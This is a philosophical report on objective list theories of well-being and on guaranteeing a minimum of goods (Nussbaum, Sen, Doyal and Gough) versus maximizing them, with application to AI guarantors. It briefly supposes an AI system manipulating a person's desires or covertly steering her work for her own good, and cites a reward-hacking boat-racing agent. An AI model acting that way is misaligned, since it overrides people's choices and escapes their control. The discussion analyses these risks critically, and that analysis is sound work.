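# Objective goods as a guaranteed minimum rather than a quantity to maximize

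## Lists of goods, and what it means to guarantee a minimum

An objective list theory of well-being is the view that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not that person wants or enjoys them. Well-being here means whatever is good for someone in its own right, which excludes money because it is good only for what it brings. A government or a powerful AI system guided by such a list could try to give people as much of every item as possible, or it could make sure that everyone has enough of each item and leave the rest to them. Philosophers and economists developed the idea of a guaranteed minimum mostly for states, in work on poverty and justice. It is also relevant to AI because the people who build AI systems must decide what those systems should pursue on other people's behalf.

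### Three theories and several lists

The usual classification of theories of well-being comes from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). On hedonistic theories, the best life for someone is the happiest one. On desire-fulfilment theories, it is the life that best fulfils that person's desires. On objective list theories, some things are good or bad for us whatever we want.

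The standard argument against hedonism uses Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life while you did nothing. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake. If he was right, something besides experience matters. However, *Well-Being*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warns against dismissing hedonism after only a quick look at this one example.

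Parfit argued against desire theories with an example from John Rawls, in which a man knows he could make great progress in applied mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. If that is what he most wants, knowing all the facts, then on a desire theory it could well be the best life for him. Many people find this hard to believe, though some accept it.

Desire theories and list theories often agree about ordinary cases but explain them differently. A desire theorist thinks that deception is bad for you because you do not want it, while a list theorist thinks that you do not want it because it is bad for you. The difference matters in practice when the desire is missing. The economist Amartya Sen drew attention to adaptive preferences, or preferences shaped by deprivation, as when very sick people sincerely report that their health is fine. If desires are the measure,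 there is little to put right in such a life, but a list theorist can still call it bad.

Proposed lists of goods differ. Parfit offered his only as an illustration: knowledge, moral goodness, the use of reason, developing one's abilities, being aware of true beauty, and having children and bringing them up well. He also listed bad things, among them betrayal, manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity. Guy Fletcher proposed achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013). In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Brad Hooker defended pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy, and argued against adding appreciation of beauty or a morally good life. Christopher Rice's examples in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) are close to Hooker's list.

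No item appears under the same name on all three of Parfit's, Fletcher's and Hooker's lists. There are so many variants that, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), it makes no sense to speak of "the" objective list theory. None of the three lists includes health, which is probably the first thing most people would want a guaranteed minimum to cover. These are lists of what is good in its own right, and Hooker counts medicine, money and sleep as merely useful. So a list for practical use will probably differ from these and include food and shelter, either because they are good in themselves or because so little else is possible without them.

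Hooker gave a test for whether a good belongs on the list. It compares two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of the candidate good. If that life is not better for the person who lives it, the candidate comes off the list. If it is better, and no other good that came with the extra amount explains the improvement, the candidate stays. The test depends on considered judgement at every step, and people's judgements differ. This is not a special problem for list theories, since hedonists and desire theorists have nothing firmer to rely on, but it matters a good deal to anyone who proposes to act on a list for other people.

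### Describing, maximizing, guaranteeing

A list by itself only describes what is good for people. Fletcher insisted that what we should do about someone who does not care for an item is a separate question, which no theory of well-being answers. One could hold a highly élitist view of the good life and still oppose every interference with people who live otherwise. On some readings, John Stuart Mill came close to that combination. The worries about lists therefore begin when someone adds an instruction about how to act on them.

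One such instruction is to treat the list as a maximization target, meaning that more of a good is always better and no level counts as enough. Hooker held that a life contains more welfare to the extent that it contains more of the goods on his list. That claim alone commits nobody to maximizing, but the list becomes a maximization target when combined with the utilitarian view that morality requires us to make total well-being as large as possible. Maximizing also requires rates of exchange between the goods, because at some point more achievement will mean less friendship. Fletcher deliberately left open the relative importance of his six items.

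The other instruction is to guarantee. A threshold is the level of one listed good that counts as enough, and the floor is the whole set of thresholds, one for each good, guaranteed to every person. Whoever secures it, whether a state or an AI system, is the guarantor. A floor needs fewer exchange rates than a maximization target, since plenty of knowledge does not make up for too little food. (If the guarantor cannot meet every threshold at once, the exchange rates come back.)

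Sen's distinction between functionings and capabilities helps specify what people should have enough of. A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as taking part in politics or being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, which the person may decline to use. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach* illustrates the difference with two people who are equally hungry, one fasting and the other starving. Their functioning is the same, but only the one fasting could eat. A capability also differs from a resource such as a bicycle, which gives most people a way to get around but doesn't help someone without legs. Ingrid Robeyns, a philosopher in the same tradition, holds that everyone should have the opportunity to belong to a community, but that someone who would rather live as a hermit should have that option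 too. She thinks we will often have to look directly at functionings for small children, who cannot yet make such choices responsibly.

The definition fits some cases awkwardly. Sen held that ridding a region of malaria enlarges the capability of the people who live there, although none of them can then choose to live with malaria. Some parts of a guaranteed minimum will be like this, such as clean air, which nobody can opt out of.

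Martha Nussbaum, the best-known advocate of a minimum defined in terms of capabilities, wants constitutions to guarantee each capability on her list up to a threshold. Jens Peter Brune places her and Elizabeth Anderson among the capability theorists who favour thresholds, while Richard Arneson leans towards equality and Robeyns leaves room for giving priority to the worst off.

### One life under two instructions

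Suppose Ruth is a stone carver in her fifties whose lungs have been damaged by decades of dust. She works six long days a week on a series of figures she regards as the point of her life, and she has one friend, whom she sees every couple of months. She could have lived differently and does not wish she had. Hooker would recognize that obsession with a goal can help a person reach it while reducing her pleasure and putting off potential friends.

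Suppose an AI system has the job of maximizing the goods in Ruth's life, and its list contains health, friendship, achievement and autonomy. It has to weigh these against each other, using weights that Ruth did not choose. If health and friendship weigh heavily, the best plan has her carving less, or carving something other than stone. If achievement weighs more, the best plan keeps her at work past the hour when she would have stopped, and her one friend becomes a distraction. The system would also have more to do after each success, since once her lungs were healthy it could still improve her fitness, and after a second friend there could be a third.

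Autonomy is on the list, so bullying Ruth would count as a loss. This gives her real protection, and a system that gave autonomy enough weight might treat her very well, but a large enough gain elsewhere would outweigh the loss. Friendship is harder to provide because, as Fletcher points out, it consists partly in the attitudes of the friends, so nobody can hand it to her. A system designed to increase her friendships would therefore have a reason to change what she wants. Hooker's account of autonomy would count this as a loss too, because it holds that Jill lacks autonomy if Jack controls her choices by controlling her value judgements. Under a maximization target, though, large enough benefits would outweigh that loss as well.

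Under a floor of capabilities, the guarantor checks whether Ruth has a real opportunity to reach each threshold. She has no such opportunity for healthy lungs, so the guarantor offers treatment, a studio with proper extraction, and enough income that a month in bed will not ruin her. For friendship, it makes sure she has free time and places to meet people if she wants to. It has then done its job, even if she takes the treatment and ignores the rest, or refuses the treatment too, finishes the figures and dies ten years early.

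Some people will think this last outcome shows what is wrong with the floor. The floor also has a drawback that has nothing to do with choice. Suppose treatment brings Ruth's lungs just above the threshold, and a cheap second course, which she would gladly accept, would make them perfect. The floor alone gives the guarantor no reason to offer the second course.

The result also depends heavily on the thresholds being for opportunities. If they had been for functionings, Ruth's refusal would have left her below the threshold, and the guarantor would have kept pressing her. Unlike the maximizer, it would stop once she reached the threshold, but until then she might not notice much difference between the two.

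### The two worries

Paternalism is, roughly, overriding or bypassing a person's choice for that person's good. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, it happens without that person's consent, and whoever acts does so only because they believe it will benefit that person. Locking Ruth out of her studio to rest her lungs would meet all three. Offering her treatment would not, because she can say no. Closing the studio because the dust was harming her apprentices would not be paternalism towards her either.

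Dworkin stresses that acting without someone's consent covers more than acting against their refusal, since the person may not know that anything is happening. If an AI system quietly steered commissions away from Ruth so that she would slow down, she would have no chance to object. A guarantor that never forces anyone could therefore still be thoroughly paternalistic.

*What is lock-in*, a post on the forum LessWrong, follows Stafforini and Vandermerwe (2023) in calling a property of the world locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. *Here Are The Pathways*, another LessWrong post, applies the term to features, typically bad ones, that last for centuries or more. In this report, lock-in means a state in which a value, rule or ruler has become very hard to change for a very long time, whether or not it is bad. The physicist Jess Riedel describes one way for this to happen,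 in which a single AI system makes decisions at the highest level and its values never change.

Permanently fixing a list of goods is uncomfortable because the list may leave something out. A guarantor that permanently adopted Hooker's list would never secure anyone's access to beauty as a good in its own right, and Parfit's list does not include friendship. Most of the philosophers who wrote these lists would presumably want to be able to revise them.

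### When means run short of nothing

States that promise a minimum often fail to provide it because they have too few doctors or too little money. The same scarcity protects people from officials who would like to keep improving them, since no ministry has the staff to arrange each person's friendships. A superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people at almost every intellectual task, would remove much of that limit. It could not supply everything, since a friend has to be willing, but for most goods on a list, what people got would depend far more on its instructions than on its means. A vague or slightly mistaken instruction that does little damage when an overworked agency follows it could therefore do great damage when a superintelligence follows it.

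*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Iason Gabriel, 2020) is an early statement of the idea that AI might serve people's objective interests. It is mainly about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Gabriel argued that designers can rarely specify everything they care about, so a system will probably pursue a proxy, and even when the proxy is almost right, maximizing it could be disastrous. He gave the example of a program that learned to play a boat-racing game for points and went round in circles collecting them without ever finishing the race.

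Gabriel compared six things that an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and moral values. By interests he meant what is best for someone "objectively speaking", such as health, nutrition, shelter, education, autonomy and social relationships. He thought people's disagreements about well-being were fairly narrow. He also thought that a system that served someone's interests would not help them self-harm, and that one that attended to everybody's interests would be less likely to hurt others. The published lists above suggest that he was a little optimistic about agreement, at least among philosophers, although there is probably more agreement about food and shelter than about beauty and virtue.

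He also thought the account incomplete. Stealing may be in my interest, but that doesn't entitle me to steal, and it would be wrong to scapegoat an innocent person even if a whole society gained by it. Interests alone do not settle how to trade one person's claims against another's, or whether future people and animals count. He came to prefer moral principles that combine some human direction with objective limits, and he kept as a rough boundary that AI should not act against people's interests. That boundary is weaker than a guaranteed minimum, because a system could respect it without doing anything to improve Ruth's lungs.

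Elsewhere in the paper, Gabriel discussed satisficing, an approach that requires only that people have enough of certain goods. He thought it might partly solve the safety problems of strong optimization, but expected maximizing moral theories to be easier to build into systems that learn by maximizing reward. Combining satisficing with objective interests gives something close to a guaranteed minimum, which a superintelligence would guarantee.

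Ruth would probably prefer to live under that arrangement than under the maximizer. But someone still has to decide what goes on the list, how much is enough, and whether anyone can change the answer later. Does guaranteeing a minimum remove the worries about paternalism and lock-in, reduce them, or turn them into worries about those decisions?

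## Nussbaum's capability thresholds

Martha Nussbaum gives some of the most detailed answers to what belongs on the list, how much is enough and whether the answers can change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls hers the most influential theory of justice based on capabilities. She wrote it as a template for national constitutions, not as a complete account of what makes a life go well. Hooker thinks friendship makes your life better whether or not you want it, while Nussbaum claims only that a government must make sure you are able to have friends. She leaves open whether your life would be worse without them. Both think that what people currently want does not settle what belongs on the list.

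### The ten capabilities

Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, lists ten areas in which every citizen should have real opportunities:

1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: having good health, including reproductive health, with adequate food and shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, being safe from assault (at home too), and having choices about sex and reproduction.
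4. Senses, imagination and thought: using one's mind with the help of a decent education, with freedom of expression and worship, and having pleasurable experiences.
5. Emotions: loving, grieving and feeling justified anger, without fear and anxiety stunting one's emotional development.
6. Practical reason: forming one's own idea of a good life and thinking critically about how to plan it.
7. Affiliation: living with other people and caring about them, and having the social conditions for self-respect, which include protection from discrimination.
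8. Other species: living with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughing, playing and enjoying recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, and owning property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

Practical reason and affiliation have a special role because they should shape how a government provides the other capabilities. If people are well fed but have no power to plan their own diet and health, Nussbaum thinks the government is looking after them like infants.

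Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities defines a minimum of justice. *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum, 2003) holds that a society that does not guarantee all ten to every citizen, up to an appropriate threshold, "falls short of being a fully just society, whatever its level of opulence". A high national average therefore does not meet the standard if some citizens remain below a threshold. The same applies within a household, where a wife may appear as well off as her husband but be unable to do well at work because she does all the caring at home.

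Nussbaum's thresholds apply to combined capabilities, which include both internal capabilities (developed traits and skills, such as being able to think critically) and the outside conditions that let someone use them. Legal rights are therefore not enough. Many women have a legal right to take part in politics but face violence if they leave the house. A government can also fail by censoring people it has educated, or by not teaching people to read, even if it permits free debate.

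She also agrees with Jonathan Wolff and Avner De-Shalit's book *Disadvantage* that people must be able to count on keeping a capability. Her example is Vasanti, a woman in the Indian state of Gujarat who had left an abusive husband and depended on a loan from her brothers. The loan gave her a range of opportunities, but her brothers could have called it in or put her out of the house at any time. A later loan from SEWA, a women's organization, gave her similar opportunities, but nobody could take them away as long as she worked regularly.

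### Why opportunities, and when something more

Nussbaum sees "a huge moral difference" between a policy that promotes health and one that promotes the capability for health, because only the second respects people's choices about how to live. Aiming at capabilities also makes her list acceptable to more people. For example, the American Amish believe that taking part in political life is wrong, so compulsory voting would violate their religion, but they support other citizens' right to vote.

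Nussbaum admits that capabilities would be pointless if nobody ever used them. But she thinks the freedom to choose has value apart from what people choose. She and Sen both reject Arneson's view that governments should make people take up healthy lifestyles. On their view, Ruth, the stone carver with damaged lungs, is entitled both to receive treatment and to refuse it.

There are a few exceptions. A government may require children to go to school, because adults cannot have many of the capabilities on the list unless they learned certain things as children. It also must not make respectful treatment optional. Nussbaum imagines a government that gives each citizen a penny, then treats them with respect if they pay it back and humiliates them if they keep it. She thinks this would be unacceptable even though everyone has a choice. She adds that almost everyone who uses the capability approach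 would ban slavery, even if a majority favoured it or the slave had signed a contract.

Only the first of these exceptions requires anyone to function in a particular way. The rule about respect restricts only the government, and the ban on slavery removes one option to keep the others open. Nussbaum gives people with severe cognitive disabilities the same list as everyone else, so they are not an exception. If someone cannot make a choice even with help, another person may exercise the capability for them, for example by voting on their behalf.

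Nussbaum is less definite about adults who want to do things that could destroy their own capabilities, such as selling their organs, taking hard drugs or boxing without gloves. She finds reasonable safety rules plausible and expects ordinary politics to settle most of these cases. She also considers the freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet unimportant, so her theory allows governments to require helmets. This leaves more room for paternalism than any of her official exceptions, and it is a little awkward given that she rejects Arneson's health policies, since a helmet law makes adults protect their health even if they don't want to. She could reply that a helmet law restricts people much less than managing their whole way of life would. That is probably right, but then her view depends on how much a policy interferes with people as well as on the difference between capability and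 functioning.

### Dignity, and agreement among people who disagree

Nussbaum picks out the abilities that justice covers by asking whether a freedom is so central that a life without it would not be worthy of human dignity. She doesn't derive them from human nature, since people are naturally capable of cruelty, which no society should cultivate. Other abilities are harmless but hardly matter, such as her example of being able to whistle Yankee Doodle Dandy while standing on one's head.

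Respecting people's dignity can require more than keeping them satisfied. Many people with severe cognitive disabilities could probably be satisfied without any education, so a government that cared only about satisfaction could choose not to pay for it. Nussbaum thinks that failing to develop the mind of a child with Down syndrome is an affront to the child's dignity, even if the child is satisfied.

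Nussbaum concedes that dignity is a vague idea that needs support from related ideas such as respect. In practice she relies mostly on the supporting arguments. To explain why play deserves special protection, she begins with the "double day" of women who do a job and then come home to all the housework and caring, which leaves them little chance of friendship, political life or good health. She then adds that play is itself part of a worthwhile life. The description of the double day might persuade someone who regards leisure as a luxury, while the word "dignity" alone probably would not.

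Nussbaum also wants people with different religions and philosophies to be able to accept the list. Following John Rawls, she presents it as a module that people can attach to their other beliefs, so she bases it on no claims about God or the ultimate purpose of life. Unlike Mill, she does not say that autonomy makes every life better, because she would then be telling members of an authoritarian religion that they live worse lives than other people. They can accept the ten opportunities for political purposes and live as they prefer, as long as they keep certain basic opportunities and a way to leave.

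Nussbaum expects that even a woman who believes in the seclusion of women could endorse the list for all women, although she would use few of the opportunities herself. This seems optimistic. A woman who has chosen seclusion only for herself could easily agree, but one who thinks it is right for her daughters has reason to object to a government that offers them a way out. Nussbaum would not change the list in response, since she goes by the quality of the arguments and not the number of supporters. The agreement she hopes for is therefore limited to people who are already willing to let others live differently.

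### No trading between thresholds

A government cannot make up for a shortfall in one capability by giving people a lot of another, or by giving them money. If it violates someone's religious freedom, that person has a claim against it even if they are comfortable, well fed and secure in every other way.

Sometimes a society seems unable to meet every threshold at once. Some poor parents in Gujarat feel that they have to keep their children out of school because the family needs the children's wages to survive. Nussbaum calls this situation tragic, meaning that every available option wrongs someone, whereas an economist would naturally ask how to make the trade-off. A child who misses out on an education suffers a loss that nobody would have to suffer in a fully just society, and no benefit to the family cancels it.

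Nussbaum thinks we can sometimes rank the options in a tragic choice, and that Sen is mistaken if he holds that we never can. In Aeschylus' play *Seven against Thebes*, Eteocles must kill his brother or let the city fall. Killing a brother is a horrible wrong, but she thinks losing the city would clearly be worse.

If a guarantor is allowed to rank the options, refusing to trade may make very little difference at the moment of choice. Someone with one dose of medicine and two patients has to give it to one of them, whatever theory they hold. The difference comes afterwards. A cost-benefit analyst is finished once they have found the best available option, whereas Nussbaum wants the government to ask how it can stop people from facing the same choice again.

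Her main example is the school meal. In *Creating Capabilities* she credits the Indian state of Kerala with pioneering flexible school hours and a free midday meal that was worth more to families than the wages their children lost by attending school. She says the programme virtually wiped out illiteracy in the state, which is probably too much credit for a single programme. India's Supreme Court later made the meal compulsory in all government schools. In a 2015 conference talk, *Aspiration and the Capabilities List*, Nussbaum instead credits Tamil Nadu with inventing the meal and says the court's order includes guidelines for calories and protein. A government that had accepted the trade-off between food and schooling might never have looked for this solution.

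Some conflicts will not have such a neat answer, and governments still need to know where to start. Nussbaum borrows two more ideas from Wolff and De-Shalit to help them decide. A fertile functioning tends to promote others, as access to credit did for Vasanti, and a corrosive disadvantage does damage in many other areas, as domestic violence does. Spending scarce money on fertile functionings may be the best way to prevent later tragedies. A government that cannot yet bring everyone up to a threshold should at least move them closer, for instance by giving everyone access to primary school before it can afford secondary school for all.

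### Adaptive preferences and the case for a list

Nussbaum thinks a government should choose a list of capabilities rather than simply ask people what they want, mainly because people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Sen had also pointed out these adaptive preferences among women who had adjusted to their second-class status. A government that relied on such preferences would conclude that the existing arrangement suits the people who are worst off under it.

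Measuring how strongly people want things does not help identify basic entitlements. Many motorcyclists would pay quite a lot to ride without a helmet, while many citizens would pay very little for the right to vote, and some would want to be paid to vote. Nussbaum still thinks the vote is a basic entitlement and riding without a helmet is not.

Nussbaum concludes that we have to make some claims about what people are entitled to that do not depend on their present preferences. Promoting freedom would not be enough, because some freedoms limit others. Rich people's freedom to make large political donations reduces the value of everyone else's vote, and a factory's freedom to pollute reduces other people's freedom to enjoy clean air. When she put this to Sen in a public discussion in 2001, he replied that freedom is always good in itself although people can use it badly, just as male strength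 is good although some men use it to beat women. Nussbaum argued that the freedom to rape one's wife without penalty is unjust by definition, so it makes no sense to call it good in itself and bad only in use. Once we accept that some freedoms matter and others don't, we have begun to list the ones that matter.

The argument from adaptive preferences is a strong reason not to rely on wants alone. It does not show that Nussbaum's ten items are the right ones, and upbringing also shapes the views of people who write such lists. Nussbaum has to rely on her arguments about dignity to justify the items. Some critics regard any list that overrides what people say they want as paternalistic.

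However, making opportunities the goal solves one practical problem. If a woman says she has no interest in education, it may be impossible to tell whether she has thought about it carefully or has given up on something she could never have had. A government that wanted her to be educated would need to know which, but one that wants her to have the opportunity can offer it in either case. In her 2015 talk, Nussbaum adds that the presence of capabilities in a society prevents pessimistic adaptive preferences from forming, so the next generation may want more. This is less help to someone whose preferences have already adapted, because she may turn down every offer and the government will still have done what justice requires.

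### Sen's refusal to fix a list

Sen accepts the argument about adaptive preferences but will not draw up a definitive list. In *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005), he says he has nothing against lists and has written several himself. He objects to what he calls "a grand mausoleum", a single list that theorists draw up without public discussion and that nobody can later change.

Amartya Sen gives three reasons against a permanent list of capabilities. First, we use capabilities for different purposes, and a list for measuring poverty need not match a list of human rights. When he helped design the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of countries' progress, he used a very short list because it had to work with the available statistics. Second, social conditions change. At India's independence in 1947 it was reasonable to concentrate on things like elementary education and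 basic health, but since the internet arrived, being able to get online has become important to all Indians. Third, public discussion can teach us that something matters. Feminist economists drew attention to freedoms that few people had clearly recognized, such as freedom from fixed family roles. A capability left off a permanent list would have zero weight for every purpose, whatever people later came to understand.

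He also thinks the weights have to change with circumstances. Food may deserve priority over shelter when people are dying of hunger, and shelter may deserve it when most people are well fed but have no protection from the weather. If either had absolute priority, the tiniest gain in it would outweigh a large loss in the other. Sen (2004) likewise holds in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* that people need to discuss which capabilities to select and how to weight them in each context.

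Nussbaum had already answered much of this in 2003. She described her list as open to revision, said it had changed over time, and left the details to each nation. But she also argued that a philosopher who tells every nation to educate its girls is taking part in public discussion rather than shutting it down. Women would need an education even if a nation decided otherwise, just as the demands of Gandhi, Martin Luther King and the early feminists were justified long before most people accepted them.

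Sen's strongest objection is therefore to a kind of list that Nussbaum does not propose. He even calls her list "extremely useful" as a statement of minimal rights against deprivation. He thinks a claim about rights has to survive open and informed discussion, including criticism from abroad, so he doesn't treat whatever a society currently accepts as right. A regime can't refute such a claim by forbidding discussion of it. Jansson (2015), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen's procedure isn't neutral about values either, because he assumes that deliberation is valuable before anyone has deliberated about it.

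Nussbaum and Sen still disagree about where to begin. She starts with a list of ten items and lets others argue for removing them, while he wants people to discuss what a list should include for each purpose. Sen's worry has some force, because Nussbaum gives freedom of speech, association and conscience a "nonnegotiable place" on the list, which is hard to reconcile with leaving them open to revision. The most charitable reading is that governments may not bargain these freedoms away, although philosophers and citizens may still argue about them. They would then resemble constitutional rights, which ministers must respect even though the country can amend them.

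### Thresholds that each nation sets

Nussbaum keeps her list abstract and leaves the exact thresholds to each nation's constitution, legislature and courts. In her view, thresholds should be high enough to challenge the country but not impossible to meet. By her account, India made schooling an enforceable right in 2010, even though many of its schools were still in miserable condition, because states such as Kerala and Tamil Nadu had shown what was possible. Thresholds also have to change over time. The free elementary education that Adam Smith admired in eighteenth-century Scotland would not be enough to get most jobs today.

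For some capabilities, having enough means having the same as everyone else. Giving women half as many votes as men would be an insult, however much influence half a vote carried. Religious freedom must also be equal, and Nussbaum thinks education may require something close to equality. Housing does not have to be equal, because people can live with dignity in decent homes that are not all alike.

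Roberts (2013) argues in *Nussbaum's political liberalism* that letting each nation set its own thresholds defeats their purpose. A threshold should separate societies that are at least minimally just from those that are not. On Nussbaum's view every nation currently fails its own threshold, so the thresholds do not make this distinction. They also give no clear basis for the aid that she thinks rich countries owe to poor ones. Suppose a poor country promises everyone six years of school and delivers five, while a rich country promises everyone a university degree and delivers it to half. The rich country is further from its own target, so measuring by local thresholds could suggest that the poor country should send money to the rich one. Roberts concludes that the threshold may need to be the same everywhere.

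In the 2015 talk, Nussbaum partly agrees. She says that in principle no nation should have to set a lower threshold than another for lack of resources that richer nations could supply. This deals with the perverse result, because the comparison is now with what other countries can afford rather than with each country's own promises. She adds that nobody should impose a common level by bypassing a country's democratic process, and she takes seriously the economist Angus Deaton's argument that most foreign aid does more harm than good. A common threshold is therefore a goal, and she admits that nobody is sure how to reach it.

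Nussbaum later withdrew one of her examples of local variation in thresholds. In 2003 she had said that stricter limits on speech might suit Germany, given its history, but would be too restrictive in the United States. After a struggle in India over Wendy Doniger's book *The Hindus*, she decided that governments and activists would abuse any exception based on a country's history. She now wants a high and nearly uniform threshold for freedom of speech, religion and association everywhere.

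Her best reply to Roberts would be to make the level universal and let only the form vary. Each country could teach its own history and languages, or pay for Ayurvedic as well as Western medicine, while everyone received equally good education and health care. This would keep most of the appeal of local choice, but it would not be easy to apply, because a difference in form can hide a difference in level. She once saw the German limits as a local way of protecting free speech, but she now thinks that accepting such differences weakens the protection. Someone would have to judge which differences are harmless, without simply deferring to each nation's own view.

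### Above the thresholds

In a 2007 ETHOS interview, *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum*, Nussbaum described her work as "a minimum threshold conception of justice". She holds that meeting the thresholds is necessary for justice but does not claim that it is sufficient. She takes no position on how a society should handle inequality among people who are all above the thresholds. Her view is therefore compatible with Rawls's, which would allow such inequalities only where they raise the position of the worst off, and with the view of others who would demand strict equality.

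Nussbaum's theory gives no reason to stop at a minimum. It does not count against offering Ruth the second course of treatment, and it does not oblige a government to leave people alone once they reach the thresholds. The capabilities on her list, particularly practical reason and the freedoms of speech, conscience and association, protect people by limiting how a government may pursue any further goal.

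## Basic needs as the content of a minimum

Nussbaum chooses her ten capabilities by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires, so people who understand dignity differently may want a different list. Need theorists instead ask what a person must have to avoid serious harm, whatever that person's aims, and call those things basic needs. One of the most detailed theories of this kind comes from the social theorists Len Doyal and Ian Gough. In *Sufficiency as a Value Standard*, Gough uses it to define a floor for everyone, with room above it for people to flourish.

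### Needing and wanting

Many claims about needs make sense only once we know the purpose. If someone says that Mary needs a hat, for example, they might mean that she needs it to avoid sunburn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* uses this example to introduce a dispute between Brian Barry and David Wiggins. Barry thought that every need is like Mary's, and that any reason to meet a need comes entirely from its purpose. An arsonist's need for a match, for example, gives nobody a reason to hand him one.

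In "Claims of Need", Wiggins replied that the word "need" has a second sense, which already includes the purpose. When we say that people need food, we mean that they will be harmed without it, and it would be odd to ask what they need it for. The disagreement matters less for a guaranteed minimum than it might seem, because either way someone has to explain what counts as harm.

Needs in Wiggins's sense differ from wants because they depend on how the world is, not on what the person thinks. A diabetic needs insulin even if she has never heard of it. This gives need theorists a direct answer to the problem of adaptive preferences, since a hungry woman who has stopped hoping for better meals needs food as much as she ever did. Wiggins gave most weight to vital needs, which cause grave harm if unmet, are very hard to change, and have almost no substitute for the thing needed.

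Wiggins also tried to define need precisely. Roughly, you need a thing if you have it in every realistic future in which you avoid harm. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, objects that this rules out many ordinary needs. Suppose you wake up at sunset in the desert in shorts and a T-shirt, and the night will be dangerously cold. You would say that you need a campfire and warm clothes. But either one would save you, as would a dune buggy, so you could avoid harm without the campfire or without the clothes. On Wiggins's definition, you need only something that will keep you warm or get you out.

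Colton is probably right about how we ordinarily talk. But the more general answer is useful for deciding what to guarantee, because a guarantor should promise protection from the cold and leave open how to provide it. Colton's complaint about harm is more serious. Wiggins never says exactly what he means by harm, and need theorists set the threshold at very different levels, from merely existing as a person to flourishing.

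David Braybrooke's book *Meeting Needs* (1987) made harm more definite by tying it to four social roles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counted something as a basic need if a person could not carry out the tasks of a citizen, parent, householder and worker without it. Even people who never have children need whatever would make parenthood a real choice. His list includes food, water, exercise and rest, a life-supporting environment, companionship, education, social recognition, sexual activity, recreation and freedom from harassment. It leaves out needs that come from a particular project, such as Ruth's need for good stone, which she has only because she is a carver.

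### From agency to two basic needs

Braybrooke's roles suit some societies better than others. In *A theory of human need*, Doyal and Gough (1991) look for a more general starting point. They argue that everyone has two basic needs, physical health and autonomy, and a right to the optimal satisfaction of both.

They define serious harm as being badly hampered in living by your own idea of a good life, whatever that idea is. Feeling anxious or unhappy does not count by itself. Gough (2014) argues in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare* that whatever people want from life, they have to form aims, work out how to achieve them and then act, nearly always among other people. To do this they need a body and a mind that work well enough. The first basic need is therefore physical health rather than survival, since someone in a deep coma on life support has survived but cannot pursue anything.

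The second basic need is autonomy of agency, the ability to make informed choices about what to do and how to do it. It depends on a person's mental health, their understanding of their own culture and what it expects of them, and their opportunities to take part in activities central to every society. Gough admits it is hard to say how many opportunities are enough, since even very oppressed people make some choices. He and Doyal also describe a higher level, critical autonomy, which requires political freedom. It is the ability to question the rules of one's culture, work with others to change them and, if necessary, leave the culture.

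Doyal and Gough argue that health can be compared across cultures, though a cultural relativist might say it means different things in different places. People from different cultures explain tuberculosis in different ways, but it disables all of them. Severe depression is a harder case, but they cite evidence of the same core symptoms across cultures, including hopelessness, indecision and lack of energy. Even if people's explanations are incompatible, we can still compare how far each person is able to live a normal life where they are.

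They argue that others must meet these needs because every society imposes duties on its members, and it is inconsistent to do so without making sure that they have what they need to carry them out. Most members of a large society are strangers to one another, so only something like a state can guarantee this to all of them. But the argument covers people only because they have duties. It does little for someone with a severe cognitive disability of whom nobody expects anything, whereas Nussbaum's appeal to dignity includes that person from the start.

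### Intermediate needs and their satisfiers

Health and autonomy are too general to guarantee directly, while particular goods are too specific, because people can eat well on many cuisines and keep dry in many kinds of house. Doyal and Gough call particular goods, services, activities and relationships "satisfiers", and accept that these vary between cultures. They look for properties that satisfiers share everywhere, such as the calories that foods provide and the protection that houses give against weather and disease-carrying pests. They group these properties into eleven "intermediate needs".

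The distinction resolves much of the apparent disagreement about what people need. Critics point out that a Bedouin may claim to need camels while a young New Yorker claims to need good internet access. Both could be right if these are what each needs to earn a living and take part in society where they live.

Something belongs among the intermediate needs only if it contributes to health or autonomy in every culture. Doyal and Gough leave out sexual relationships, for instance, because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them. They rely on natural and social science to apply the test, and they also want to hear from the people whose needs are in question, who know things about their own lives that experts do not. Gough, in *Lists and thresholds*, concedes that he and Doyal have not worked out exactly how to reconcile the two kinds of knowledge. In the same chapter he compares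 their list with Nussbaum's, item by item:

| Intermediate need | Mainly serves | Nearest of Nussbaum's capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nutritious food and clean water | Health | Bodily health |
| Protective housing | Health | Bodily health |
| Safe workplace | Health | No clear match |
| Safe physical environment | Health | No clear match |
| Safe birth control and child-bearing | Health | Bodily health; bodily integrity |
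| Appropriate health care | Health | No clear match |
| Secure childhood | Autonomy | Bodily integrity; emotions |
| Close personal relationships | Autonomy | Emotions |
| Physical security | Autonomy | Bodily integrity |
| Economic security | Autonomy | Control over one's environment |
| Appropriate education | Autonomy | Senses, imagination and thought |

The lists also agree at the more general level. Gough matches practical reason with autonomy, bodily integrity with health, and affiliation with the social participation that both basic needs make possible. He finds this encouraging because he and Doyal wrote their book without knowing Nussbaum's work.

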